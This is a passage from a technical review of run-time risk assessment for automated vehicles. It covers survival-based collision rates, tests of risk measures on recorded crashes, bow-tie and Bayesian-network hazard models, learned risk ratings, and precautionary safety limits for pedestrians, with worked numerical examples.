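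A car can calculate how its uncertainty about each vehicle's position will spread, instead of sampling paths. *Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2024) assumes that vehicles keep their speed, and centers a bell-shaped distribution that widens over time on each predicted position. The overlap between two vehicles' distributions gives a collision probability for each future moment.

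The next problem is how to combine those moments. Suppose the planned path carries a 10% chance of hitting a cyclist in two seconds and, if that does not happen, a 20% chance of hitting a van in four. The van adds only 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, to the total, because the car reaches it in only 90% of cases. The total probability of a collision is 28%. If half of the cyclist collisions and one in 20 of the van collisions cause a severe injury, the expected number of severe injuries is

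0.1 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.059

The van is the likelier collision, but the cyclist accounts for 85% of the expected harm.

The continuous version uses the instantaneous collision rate h and the escape rate e, at which predictions become invalid. Over a horizon H,

expected harm = ∫ D(s) h(s) S(s) ds, from s = 0 to H

S(s) = exp(−∫ (h + e) du), from u = 0 to s

where D(s) is the predicted damage from a collision at time s. S(s) is the survival function, the probability that neither a collision nor an escape has happened by then. *Optimization of Velocity Ramps with Survival Analysis for Intersection Merge-Ins* (2023) uses a calculation of this kind to choose how a car should change speed as it joins traffic. Setting D to 1 gives the probability of a collision instead of the expected harm.

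In Eggert and Puphal's test, the survival function reduced false alarms. A score that used only the greatest overlap between two position distributions gave 1.36 seconds' warning of crashes between cars in line, almost as much as the survival-based score. But it raised false alarms in 15 of the 28 scenarios without a crash, compared with 3 for the survival-based score.

Severity can change the result just as much. Westhofen quotes a rough formula for the probability that a collision between two vehicles is fatal, (Δv ÷ 31.74)⁴, where Δv is the sudden change in a vehicle's speed in m/s. If the vehicles have equal mass, each one's speed changes by half the closing speed. The car-following collision, with a closing speed of 21 km/h, would then be fatal in about 7 cases in 100,000. At 72 km/h, the figure would be about 1 in 100, roughly 140 times as high.

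The survival calculation depends on the accuracy of the rate h. An exact rate would require the joint distribution of all possible future collisions, which Weiss and Behl consider infeasible to compute. They instead treat each moment separately, which can exaggerate the risk because successive moments are closely related. Suppose another driver has a 10% chance of pulling into the car's path, and the two vehicles would then overlap at ten successive steps of the prediction. Treating every step as a new 10% chance gives a total of 65%, although the driver makes only one decision. Sampling whole paths avoids this error because each path that leads to a collision counts once.

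### From a score to injuries per hour

Only some of these measures produce a probability, and none directly gives a rate that developers could compare with a long-run limit. For an estimate with horizon H, in hours, the conversion is

injuries per hour = P(collision within H) × P(injury if they collide) ÷ H

Suppose records show that one in 100,000 moments with a time to collision of about 2 seconds leads to a crash within the next five seconds, and that one in ten of those crashes injures someone. The probability of an injury is then one in a million per five seconds, which is again 720 injuries per million hours. This figure averages over all the recorded moments with that time to collision, including some when the driver was attentive and already braking and others when the driver was looking at a phone.

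| Measure | Output | Needed to get injuries per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to collision | A time | How often each value leads to a crash within a stated period, and how often such crashes injure someone |
| Required braking | An acceleration, or a margin if divided by the available braking | The same crash and injury frequencies, for roads with similar grip |
| Time to react | A time | How often the car fails to act in the time left, and the injuries that follow |
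| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Yes or no | How often others exceed the assumed limits, how often the car fails to respond properly, and the injuries that follow |
| Instantaneous Safety Metric | A class of situation, or a probability once drivers' choices have probabilities | Those probabilities for a stated period, and the chance of injury |
| Sampled paths weighted by time to react | A threat level from 0 to 1 | Collision probabilities that include the car's own reactions, and the chance of injury |
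| Survival calculation without damage | A probability within the horizon | Calibrated collision and escape rates, and the chance of injury |
| Survival calculation with damage | Expected harm within the horizon | Calibrated rates, and damage expressed as injuries of a stated severity |

*PRISMA* (2023) describes a method that uses recorded traffic to estimate the probability that a given situation will lead to a crash in the near future. Its example covers one vehicle following another, and the paper leaves sideways movements, pedestrians and encounters between several road users to later work.

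### Tests on recorded crashes

*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested five measures on two sets of recordings of people driving. The first set, from a US study of 100 cars, contained 180 sequences that led to a crash or near-crash and 129 safe ones. The second contained crashes from a larger US study, SHRP2.

Three of the measures use formulas: time to collision in two dimensions, time advantage (the predicted interval between two vehicles passing the same point), and the Emergency Index, which is based on the evasive braking required. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) presents the fourth, which learns how much space drivers normally leave in a given situation and scores how unusually small the current gap is.

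Li and colleagues trained the fifth themselves. Nobody can label each instant of a recording with its true risk, so they used about 10,000 pairs of moments in which one was probably more dangerous than the other. For example, a moment shortly before a crash should score higher than an earlier one, and shortening a gap should raise the score. If the two moments score R₁ and R₂, the modelled probability that the first is riskier is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

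In the results, precision is the share of alarms that were justified, with the alarm threshold set low enough to catch at least 90% of the dangerous sequences. Warning time is the longest average warning a measure could give while keeping at least 90% of its alarms justified.

| Measure | Precision, 100 cars | Warning time, 100 cars | Precision, SHRP2 | Warning time, SHRP2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
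| Time to collision | 65% | 3.29 s | 0% | 1.83 s |
| Time advantage | 98% | 2.94 s | 76% | 0.75 s |
| Emergency Index | 97% | 3.45 s | 70% | 2.09 s |
| Unusually small gap | 97% | 3.49 s | 94% | 2.63 s |
| Learned from pairs | 99% | 4.32 s | 94% | 5.96 s |

Li and colleagues do not explain the 0% for time to collision, but it may mean that no threshold detected 90% of the crashes. The formulas did much worse on the second set, while the two learned measures still performed well. *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* reports a larger test of the small-gap approach on 2,591 crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2. A basic version scored 0.9 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and detection, and left a median of 2.6 seconds to prevent a collision.

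These results are good evidence that motion reveals danger a few seconds ahead, but precision would be far lower on the road. More than half of the sequences from the 100 cars were dangerous, and a precision of 99% corresponds to about one false alarm in the 129 safe sequences. If only one sequence in 10,000 were dangerous, which may be closer to ordinary driving, then at the same false-alarm rate only about one alarm in 90 would be justified. Even that may be optimistic, because Li and colleagues excluded safe sequences with braking harder than 1.5 m/s², so the test contained few of the harmless but abrupt manoeuvres that are most likely to cause false alarms.

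The long warning times of the measure learned from pairs also call for some caution. It was trained to score any moment from a dangerous sequence above any moment from a safe one, so it may partly detect the kind of traffic in which crashes happen, which could still be useful for choosing a speed. Its score is only a ranking, so twice the score does not mean twice the probability of harm. The small-gap score is not a probability of harm either, because how unusual a gap is does not determine whether it is dangerous.

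### Other people's reactions and the car's own faults

Schneider and colleagues argue that time to collision and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety are not enough for human-like risk assessment because they ignore how road users interact. When a car joins a motorway, for example, drivers already there often slow down or change lane to make room. A prediction that assumes everyone keeps their speed may show a collision where experienced drivers see an ordinary merge. They suggest adding knowledge about such situations, for instance through Bayesian networks.

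A minimum-distance rule assumes the worst case, so it doesn't need to predict what other people intend or how they will react. *Efficient statistical validation* presents this as a strength. The rule keeps a car safe as long as everyone stays within the assumed limits, but it doesn't help a car that is waiting for a 79-metre gap in heavy traffic. Methods based on recorded driving handle reactions better because the records include them. *PRISMA*, for example, makes no separate assumption about how drivers behave. However, people may react differently to an automated car, especially once they learn that it always gives way.

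The escape rate in the survival calculation accounts for reactions only roughly, because it treats every departure from the prediction as an escape, even a swerve that avoids one vehicle and hits another. Sampling several vehicles' paths together could capture such a sequence if each path depends on what the others do.

The measures also leave out the car's own faults unless engineers add them. Known faults are fairly easy to include. If a monitor reports that the brakes can slow the car at no more than 4 m/s², the car can recalculate its required braking margin, time to react and minimum distance. Engineers can include other dangers in the survival calculation by adding their rates. Eggert and Puphal add a rate for losing control in a bend, and an engineer could add another for sudden brake failure.

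Watching traffic, however, cannot provide the rate of brake failure or the chance that the sensors have missed someone. Every measure in the table leaves out an undetected pedestrian, such as a child hidden behind the parked van, because the car has no measured gap or closing speed for that person. The car could add an imaginary child to its prediction and calculate how hard it would have to brake, but it would still need to know how often a real child is there.

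## Estimating risk from hazard models built during development

While developing an autonomous car, engineers usually analyze hazards such as brake failure or a child hidden from view. They list what could go wrong, what would cause it and which safeguards should prevent it, often with a probability for each step. These probabilities are normally averages over all the conditions the car will meet. If the engineers also work out how each probability changes with rain, a blurred camera or a failed radar, the car can look up the values for current conditions and recalculate the risk as it drives.

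A hazard model can have so many states that a car needs a simpler one to keep its risk estimate up to date. In *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, Gleirscher (2017) studied a hazard model that a safety controller could use to choose countermeasures on the road. Ten causes, including bad weather, low fuel and an inattentive driver, combined into 7,128 states with 51,984 transitions. Counting only the direct ways into a hazardous state left 112 states and 372 transitions. The links between causes also change with the situation. For example, an inattentive driver makes a near-collision more likely only if that person is driving.

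### From a hazard diagram to a collision rate

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the problem with bow-tie diagrams, which safety engineers have long used to describe hazards. The left side of the diagram shows threats, which are events that could lead to a loss of control. That loss of control is the single "top event" in the middle, and its possible consequences are on the right. The diagram also includes barriers, which should either prevent the top event (on the left) or stop it from causing harm (on the right).

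The main example is a simulated car whose neural network controls steering and speed using camera images. The threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the car's path. The first barrier is the network, which should slow the car in time. If it doesn't, the car approaches an obstruction at an unsafe speed, which is the top event. The second barrier is radar-based automatic emergency braking. If that fails too, the consequence is a collision.

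Each threat has a rate and each barrier has a probability of success. Both can depend on the state s, which consists of the car's known faults, the conditions around it and the readings of its run-time monitors. For a single threat,

collisions per minute = threats per minute × P(driving system fails | s) × P(emergency braking fails | s)

If there are several threats, their contributions to the top event are added before the last multiplication.

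Suppose the car meets one threat a minute, the driving system handles 90% of threats, and emergency braking prevents a collision in 80% of the remaining cases. The collision rate is then 1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02 a minute. If the radar fails, emergency braking prevents no collisions and the rate rises to 0.1 a minute. The table adds a blurred camera, which reduces the driving system's success rate to 70%. All these figures are invented.

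| State of the car | Driving system fails | Emergency braking fails | Collisions per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No faults | 10% | 20% | 0.02 |
| Blurred camera | 30% | 20% | 0.06 |
| Failed radar | 10% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Both faults | 30% | 100% | 0.3 |

The blurred camera multiplies the rate by three and the failed radar multiplies it by five, so together they multiply it by 15. The car could not work out this combined increase from two separate fault alarms.

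The same diagram can also give the long-run risk, which is the average of the present rates, weighted by how long each one applies. If the radar is out of order 1% of the time and the camera is always clear, the average is 0.0208 collisions a minute, only 4% above the rate for a car without faults. Developers can therefore calculate both the average and the present rate from one model, with one definition of a collision. None of the usual measures of motion allows this.

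Hartsell and colleagues also assign each event a severity class and set a maximum acceptable rate for each class, much as a quantitative risk norm does. If the estimated rate exceeds the limit, the corresponding claim in the safety case no longer holds, and the system takes a simple precaution. The car stops, or an underwater vehicle surfaces.

If a car cannot determine its state, it should calculate the collision rate for each possible state and then average the results. The formula Hartsell and colleagues give for this case instead multiplies the average rate of the top event by the average failure probability of the last barrier. This underestimates the collision rate if the same conditions raise both. Suppose there is a 10% chance of heavy rain. In heavy rain, the top event occurs 0.5 times a minute and emergency braking fails 60% of the time. Otherwise, the top event occurs 0.1 times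 a minute and braking fails 20% of the time. The correct rate is 0.048 collisions a minute, but multiplying the averages gives 0.034. Their test avoids this problem because it supplies the conditions to the car.

### Where the probabilities come from

Hartsell and colleagues measured how well a barrier works by simulating many scenes that contained only one threat, varying the weather and the camera faults, and counting how often the top event followed. They used 300 scenes to test the driving system's response to other vehicles. If a barrier failed in k out of n scenes with a particular fault, they estimated its failure probability with that fault as (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), the same correction for limited data that BMW's framework applies to sensor tests. The network seemed to recognise pedestrians about as well as vehicles, so they used the same probabilities for both.

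Seven monitor readings affect this barrier. Each of the three cameras has one detector for blur and another for blocked images, and a seventh monitor measures how far the scene differs from the training images. Testing every combination would take far more than 300 scenes, so Hartsell and colleagues estimate the effect of each reading separately and combine the results. For two conditions, they multiply the barrier's success probabilities under each and divide by its overall success probability. If the driving system succeeds 90% of the time overall, 80% with a blurred camera and 75% in very bright light, the estimate for both conditions together is 0.8 × 0.75 ÷ 0.9, or about 67%.

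This shortcut assumes that the conditions are independent of each other, both in general and among the occasions when the barrier succeeds, so each condition must change the chance of success by the same factor whatever the other conditions are. Otherwise the estimate will be wrong, and it can exceed 100%. For example, if the system succeeds 90% of the time overall, 95% of the time when the first of two cameras is clear, and 95% of the time when the second is clear, the estimate for when both are clear is 100.3%. The method needs much less data than testing every combination, but engineers should check its estimates for the combinations that matter most.

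The number of simulations also limits how low the estimated risk can go. With 300 scenes and no failures, the correction gives a failure probability of 1 in 302. Two such barriers in a row would let through about one threat in 91,000. At one threat a minute, the estimate would be roughly 660 collisions per million hours, even though neither barrier failed in simulation. By comparison, Waymo's fleet has about 13 injury crashes per million hours. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling would rarely produce a failure in a production vehicle, and suggest choosing more dangerous scenes in future work.

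### A test on simulated collisions

Hartsell and colleagues tested the collision estimates in CARLA, a driving simulator, using 46 scenes with different amounts of cloud, rain and standing water. They also blurred or partly blocked the cameras and made some images too bright. Over 608 one-minute runs, the car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute. The number of collisions generally rose with the estimated rate, but estimates above one collision a minute tended to be too high.

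To check whether a changing rate was worth using, they compared it with the best fixed rate, the observed average of 0.829. They used the log likelihood to measure how probable each rate made the actual numbers of collisions, with values closer to zero being better. The changing rate scored −709.8 and the fixed rate −740.7, even though they had calculated the fixed rate from the same collisions it had to predict.

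The difference of 30.9 means that the changing rate made the results as a whole about 26 trillion times as probable. Spread over 608 runs, that makes each result about 5% more probable on average. The test is therefore strong evidence that the risk varies with the conditions the model uses, even though chance still largely determines what happens in any one minute. It doesn't show that the car needs such a detailed model, because a simpler changing rate, such as one based on rain alone, might do nearly as well.

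The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its readings are much slower. They lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds on a desktop computer with four graphics processors. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers about 1.6 metres in the extra time, so engineers would have to run the monitors separately from the driving system or make them faster.

Hartsell and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. An obstacle within 30 metres counts as a threat, and the top event is an obstacle within 5 metres. They estimated the barrier probabilities from 350 simulations with obstacles of different sizes and faulty thrusters. In their example, one thruster's efficiency drops to 60% after 45 seconds, and the estimated probability of a collision rises to 0.25. The vehicle then redistributes its thrust, and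 the estimate falls to 0.15. The estimate changes in the right direction, but Hartsell and colleagues were still checking the probabilities against larger numbers of simulations.

The collision rate in the driving test was about 50 an hour, nearly four million times Waymo's rate of injury crashes, although many of the simulated collisions might hurt nobody. Good estimates at such a high rate are little evidence that the method could tell a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour from 10⁻⁶. A good driving system may fail mainly through rare problems that nobody put in the diagram, rather than through the bad weather and blurred cameras that cause many of a poor system's failures.

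The method also assumes that barriers fail independently. Rain can affect two barriers without breaking this assumption, as long as each barrier's probability takes the rain into account. The assumption can fail when barriers share a cause that the state leaves out. Suppose emergency braking fails in 20% of tests with randomly chosen obstacles, but in 50% of cases where the driving system has already missed the obstacle, perhaps because some obstacles are hard for both cameras and radar to detect. The true rate in the first example would then be 0.05 collisions a minute, not 0.02. Engineers can reduce this error by testing emergency braking on obstacles that the driving system misses.

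Werling and colleagues handle dependence with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. They treat simpler fault and event trees as a useful first estimate, but warn that these trees can understate the risk. In their example, the quality of vehicle tracking is related to the injury from a collision. Motorcycles could create such a link, because they may be harder to track than cars and their riders are easier to hurt. A Bayesian network can represent this, but engineers need data on how the variables occur together.

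In the driving test, the rates of the two threats were fixed averages for the simulator. An estimate based on fixed rates depends on the state of the cameras and the weather, but it is the same on an empty road as beside a queue of school traffic. Measures based on motion respond to the vehicle ahead but usually ignore faults in the car. The bow-tie method allows the threat rate to vary with place and time. For the parked van, developers could use a higher rate of people stepping out near schools at closing time, if they had the records to estimate it.

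### Separate estimates for the situation and the system

Developers can estimate the danger around a car separately from the car's ability to handle it. Schneider and colleagues base their dynamic risk management on this division, and call the two parts dynamic risk assessment and dynamic capability assessment. For example, a car with weak brakes might have to slow down in heavy traffic but be able to continue normally on an empty road.

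Conditional safety certificates describe a system's capabilities. Before the system goes into service, safety experts write down what it can guarantee and which conditions each guarantee requires. The logic is simple enough for engineers to develop with conventional safety methods, and an independent body can check it. During operation, the system only has to determine which conditions are true.

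The certificates are particularly useful when machines from different manufacturers work together. In one example, a baler towed by a tractor controls the tractor's speed and steering. The baler's manufacturer can analyse the danger of unwanted acceleration, but does not know which tractor a farmer will use, so the baler's certificate specifies what it needs from the tractor. Once the two are connected, the tractor sends its guarantees, and the baler uses them to set a maximum speed. If the tractor's guarantees are weaker, the pair can still work at a lower speed.

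To assess the situation, the researchers use SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment). Reich and Trapp (2020) proposed it to replace worst-case assumptions with the kind of knowledge that human drivers use. Its Bayesian networks include causes that may change a road user's behaviour before the change is visible in their motion.

Suppose a car is following another towards a pedestrian crossing. The driver ahead will brake hard within three seconds with a probability of 30% if someone is about to cross, and 1% otherwise. A person standing at the kerb is about to cross with a probability of 40%. The probability of hard braking is then

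0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.126

If the kerb looks empty, there may still be a 2% chance that someone is about to cross, which makes the probability of hard braking 0.016. With these invented figures, hard braking is eight times as likely when a person is at the kerb, although time to collision is the same in both cases. SINADRA's software then turns the predicted behaviour into a range of possible paths and estimates the risk from them.

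*Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) connects such a network to the car's motion planner. The network estimates what a nearby road user will probably do. The planner chooses a path that keeps the probability of breaking a safety constraint below a set limit, with emergency braking as a backup. The limit is only as reliable as the network's probabilities. If the network estimates a 1% chance that the road user will brake hard when the true chance is 10%, the car will break its constraint much more often than its developers intended.

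Less pessimistic risk estimates can make a system faster. In a project with Hitachi on warehouse robots, the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE predicted that its methods would cut the robots' movement time by 20% where people and robots move in similar directions. This prediction covers only speed, so a warehouse would also need evidence that the faster robots don't hurt more people than the slower ones.

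Driving involves a similar trade-off. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the car could adjust the parameters of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In the earlier example of two vehicles at 30 m/s, the minimum gap was 28 metres because the vehicle ahead might brake at 8 m/s². If the car estimates that the vehicle ahead will brake no harder than 6 m/s², the minimum gap falls to 9 metres. The shorter gap would make it much easier to join busy traffic, but it would be far too short if the vehicle ahead then braked at 8 m/s².

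Separating capability from risk can also count the same problem twice. If a camera image is unclear, the capability assessment may lower the car's guaranteed detection range, while the risk assessment accounts for a possible undetected person nearby. The car could then slow down twice for one fault. Schneider and colleagues accept that the two assessments overlap here and that engineers must carefully divide the work between them.

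### Learning the ratings from data

Machine learning could replace some of the expert judgement in these models. In *LADRI*, Patel and Liggesmeyer (2024) propose a neural network that continuously rates a car's situation on the ISO 26262 scales for severity and controllability. They contrast it with SINADRA, whose networks infer risk from knowledge about the situation. In one simulation, a car is following another at a steady 60 km/h when a fault makes the rear car accelerate. The situation becomes critical much faster when the acceleration is stronger. Patel and Liggesmeyer acknowledge that the network cannot explain its ratings, which would make it hard to use in a safety case.

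A doctoral thesis by Patel, *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems*, develops the idea further. Patel simulated a car with adaptive cruise control and recorded its motion every tenth of a second. He calculated eight measures from these recordings, including time to collision, required braking and kinetic energy, and trained four kinds of model on them. The best, based on decision trees, rated severity correctly 99.92% of the time and controllability 99.89% of the time. Neural networks were correct 91% and 87% of the time, respectively.

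These figures are much less impressive than they look, because Patel assigned the "correct" ratings using fixed rules rather than basing them on crashes or injuries. The rules use time to collision, required braking and the minimum distance for avoiding a crash, which the models also receive as inputs. A model that is 99.9% accurate has therefore learned to reproduce the rules almost perfectly, but a few lines of ordinary software could apply them without error. As expected, Patel's analysis found that the inputs used in the rules mattered most.

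The rules are doubtful measures of harm. Any time to collision below 5 seconds gets the highest severity rating, even for a car approaching a bumper 4 metres away at 1 m/s. The rule for minimum distance seems to be reversed. It treats 30 metres or more as safest, but the printed formula gives the distance needed to avoid a crash, which grows with speed. With the thesis's settings, that distance is about 140 metres when both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and 16 metres when both are travelling at 5 m/s, so the rule would rate the slower cars as more dangerous, whatever the actual gap. The thesis's discussion of its results treats the figure more like the actual gap.

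Patel also tested the best model in new simulated situations, including emergency braking in heavy rain and another vehicle cutting in. The model usually followed the rule-based ratings closely, but was late in giving the worst controllability rating when the vehicle ahead braked hard at 27 m/s. The thesis presents the ratings partly as a way for engineers to find dangerous situations and set safety goals for particular contexts before a car goes into service. They could be useful for that even if they are not accurate enough to control a car. Estimating injuries per hour would require training the model on actual outcomes, or at least on simulated injuries, and estimating how often each situation occurs, whereas Patel gives exposure the highest rating throughout.

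Reliance on expert judgement is also a concern for robots that work beside people. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more objective hazard analysis to support risk assessment, partly to reduce that reliance. However, removing experts from the final calculation achieves little if the training data still contains thresholds that they set and nobody checked.

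### Adding uncertainty about a learned component

Engineers can also connect a hazard analysis to doubts about a neural network. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for the object detector of a car that parks itself. The car must not hit a pedestrian unless it is standing still. Their method has five steps:

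1. List what the car must be able to do, such as detect an obstacle, and which conditions could affect each ability.
2. Trace the events that could lead to a collision with a pedestrian and those that could follow it, and link each event to measurable conditions such as fog, lighting or speed.
3. Turn the resulting fault tree into a Bayesian network. Where several causes must all be present, the network multiplies their probabilities. Where any one is enough, it calculates the chance that at least one occurs.
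4. Add evidence about the detector, including how well its training data cover the relevant situations, how well it performed in tests and how certain it is of its answers.
5. While the car is operating, enter the current conditions and calculate the confidence in the detector.

Monte Carlo dropout measures the detector's certainty. The car processes the same image several times, randomly switching off different parts of the neural network each time. If the answers vary a lot, the detector is uncertain. This alone may not be enough in fog, because the detector can give the same wrong answer every time. The Bayesian network can then lower the confidence because fog is present, even if the answers agree.

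The conditions in the network also define the operational design domain (ODD). For example, heavy rain means at least 0.77 cm an hour, and the thickest class of fog means visibility below 60 metres. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance suggest refining the ODD's limits with rules learned from simulations. Engineers would need to review such rules carefully, because two of the printed examples conflict. For some conditions at 60 km/h, one puts the car outside its ODD and the other puts it inside.

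The implementation is a proof of concept, and experts supply many of the initial probabilities. It produces a degree of confidence in the object detector and a measure of how uncertain that confidence is, but not yet a rate of harm. The confidence could serve as a barrier's success probability in a bow-tie diagram. If a parking car met a pedestrian once every ten minutes and had no other safeguard, a fall in the detector's success probability from 99.9% to 99% would raise the rate of missed pedestrians from 0.006 to 0.06 an hour. This works only if 99% confidence means that the detector succeeds on 99 out of 100 such occasions, which expert judgement alone can't establish.

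### Should a system set its own integrity requirements?

The most ambitious use of these methods would be to let a system decide how dependable its safeguards need to be at each moment. The organisers of the DATE session on dynamic risk assessment ask whether it is reasonable to use algorithms "that determine integrity levels at runtime". A car could work out which integrity level its situation requires and use only functions that meet it. It can't raise the level of its own software on the road, because that level depends on how engineers developed the software.

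Assessing risk during operation is useful because requirements set in advance have to cover situations much worse than the present one. Schneider and colleagues describe run-time risk assessment as a partly dynamic hazard analysis, which amounts to analysing the safety requirements while the system operates. Suppose a steering failure at 100 km/h is rated 4 for exposure, 3 for severity and 3 for controllability. The total of 10 requires level D. At walking pace in an empty car park, severity and controllability might each be 1, and the total of 6 requires only ordinary quality management. A car that had lost its level D steering safeguard could still use a simpler safeguard to drive slowly to a parking space, rather than block the road.

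The main objection is that the software making this decision would have to be at least as dependable as the safeguard it replaces. If it wrongly classified a motorway as a car park, it would relax the requirement when the car needed level D. Conventional software could probably check speed and location reliably enough. It is much harder to show that software can reliably recognise whether people are nearby, because that usually depends on machine learning.

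The session's organisers also raise a moral objection. Judging risk during operation involves deciding how much risk is acceptable, and many people would not want a car to make that decision about the pedestrians around it. Developers can largely avoid this problem by setting the limits themselves, so that the car only estimates whether it meets them. The developers would still be responsible for the limits, which regulators could examine before the car went into service.

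A car would also need to treat exposure differently. In Werling and colleagues' example of a vehicle stopped partly in the lane, the hazard requires only level B because its exposure rating is 2. Once the car is in that situation, exposure is certain. If the car therefore uses the highest exposure rating, as Patel does, the total rises from 8 to 10 and the hazard requires level D. The car would then reject its own level B safeguard in every such encounter, even though its developers had already accounted for the danger in their long-run calculation. Keeping the rating at 2 avoids this conflict, but the result then describes the hazard's average importance instead of the present risk.

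It seems safest for experts to decide beforehand which requirements apply in which situations, as they do for conditional safety certificates, and for the car to select among them. Schneider and colleagues hope that such flexible layers will work well enough that their conventional last safeguard rarely has to act. However, a safeguard designed for the worst case will sometimes brake when the estimated risk is low, so the car can't always drive as fast as a perfect estimate would allow.

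## Turning a long-run limit into a limit for the present situation

A car that can estimate its present risk still needs a limit to compare that estimate with. Its developers set a limit that applies over millions of hours, and the car must convert that limit into a speed for the next few seconds. The most direct method so far is precautionary safety, which researchers at Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software, and their academic partners have worked on since 2021.

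For each kind of loss that the developers want to limit, such as a severe impact with a pedestrian, the car checks whether

events per hour × P(loss | event, planned response) ≤ permitted losses per hour

An event is anything that could lead to the loss unless someone reacts, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Its rate depends on the present situation. The planned response is what the car would do if the event happened, for example how hard it would brake. If the product is too large, the car slows down or keeps further away, and repeats the calculation until the result is within the limit. If several kinds of event can cause the same loss, the car adds up their contributions before comparing the total with the limit.

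Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once in 1,000 hours on a certain road, and the risk norm permits one severe impact in 10 million hours. Over 10 million hours there will be 10,000 such events, so at most one in 10,000 may end in a severe impact. On a road where pedestrians step out once in 100,000 hours, there will be only 100 events, so up to one in 100 may end in a severe impact. The car can therefore drive faster on the second road with the same sensors and brakes.

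### Worked limits for pedestrians

Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, use a norm that draws on Swedish injury data. It sorts impacts with pedestrians by speed and sets a minimum average time between impacts of each kind. They also assume an average time between pedestrians appearing on each type of road. Dividing the second time by the first gives the largest share of these encounters that may end in each kind of impact.

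| Road and its speed | Hours between pedestrians | Impact below 10 km/h | 10–20 km/h | 20–30 km/h | 30–40 km/h | Above 40 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norm: hours between impacts | | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Urban, 30 km/h | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Urban, 50 km/h | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
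| Urban, 70 km/h | 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Highway, 30 km/h | 100,000 | No limit | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Highway, 50 km/h | 1 million | No limit | No limit | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Highway, 70 or 100 km/h | 10 million | No limit | No limit | No limit | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

In one example, simulations show that a car driving at 60 km/h on a 70 km/h urban road would hit 5% of these pedestrians at an impact speed of 10 to 20 km/h. That is one such impact in 200,000 hours, five times the rate the norm permits, so the car may not drive at 60 km/h there. Its developers can improve its braking and perception until the share falls to 1%, or make it drive more slowly.

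The residential street with the parked van belongs in the strictest row of the table. At 30 km/h on wet tarmac, the car would still be moving at about 17 km/h when it hit someone who stepped out 10 metres ahead. The limit for a collision at that speed is one pedestrian in 10,000. If one in 1,000 steps out at about that distance, the risk at 30 km/h is at least ten times the limit. At 20 km/h, the car would stop in time.

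"No limit" means that the car would meet the norm even if it hit every pedestrian it encountered at that speed, because it would encounter so few. Nobody would accept a car that made no attempt to brake for a person on a motorway. The norm alone doesn't rule out such a car, so developers also need ordinary rules of conduct.

Krook and colleagues then show how to turn a permitted share into a requirement on the car's components. On a 50 km/h urban road, the car may hit at most one pedestrian in 100 at below 10 km/h. They would prove mathematically that the car hits nobody as long as certain assumptions hold, including a top speed for pedestrians, a maximum error in locating them, and brakes that deliver almost exactly the braking the planner specifies. If the assumptions fail in at most 1% of encounters, the car hits at most 1% of pedestrians, and developers can divide that 1% among sensing,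 planning and braking.

This makes testing easier, because engineers can check much of the sensing requirement on recorded data without driving the complete car again. But the proof doesn't show how fast the car would be going if an assumption failed. On the same road, the limit for impacts above 40 km/h is one pedestrian in a million, so unless developers also study what happens after a failure, they would have to keep failures down to one in a million. The paper leaves open how to confirm the assumption about pedestrians.

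### Where the two factors come from

The exposure figures in the table are round assumptions, and a car will drive too fast if its exposure estimate is too low. To guard against this, *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2022) uses statistical confidence limits for both exposure and perception failures. Suppose a fleet has recorded ten pedestrians stepping out in 10,000 hours. The best estimate is one in 1,000 hours, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 590 (the upper 95% limit). With a norm of one severe impact in 10 million hours, the permitted share is then one in 17,000, compared with one in 10,000 under the best estimate. After a million hours with 1,000 events, the upper limit is one in 950 hours and the permitted share rises to about one in 10,500. The additional data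 allows the car to drive a little faster, even though the street is no safer.

Engineers usually have to estimate the probability of a loss after an event by simulation. If one event in 10,000 leads to a loss, they would have to simulate a million events to see about 100 losses, and repeat this for every speed and road condition. Subset simulation reduces the work by splitting the rare outcome into a series of more likely steps. For example, a chance of one in 10,000 can be split into four successive steps, each with a chance of one in ten. Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025) tested the method in *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, on vehicles cutting in ahead of a car with a limited sensing range. It gave injury probabilities comparable to those from random sampling, with less than a thousandth of the samples.

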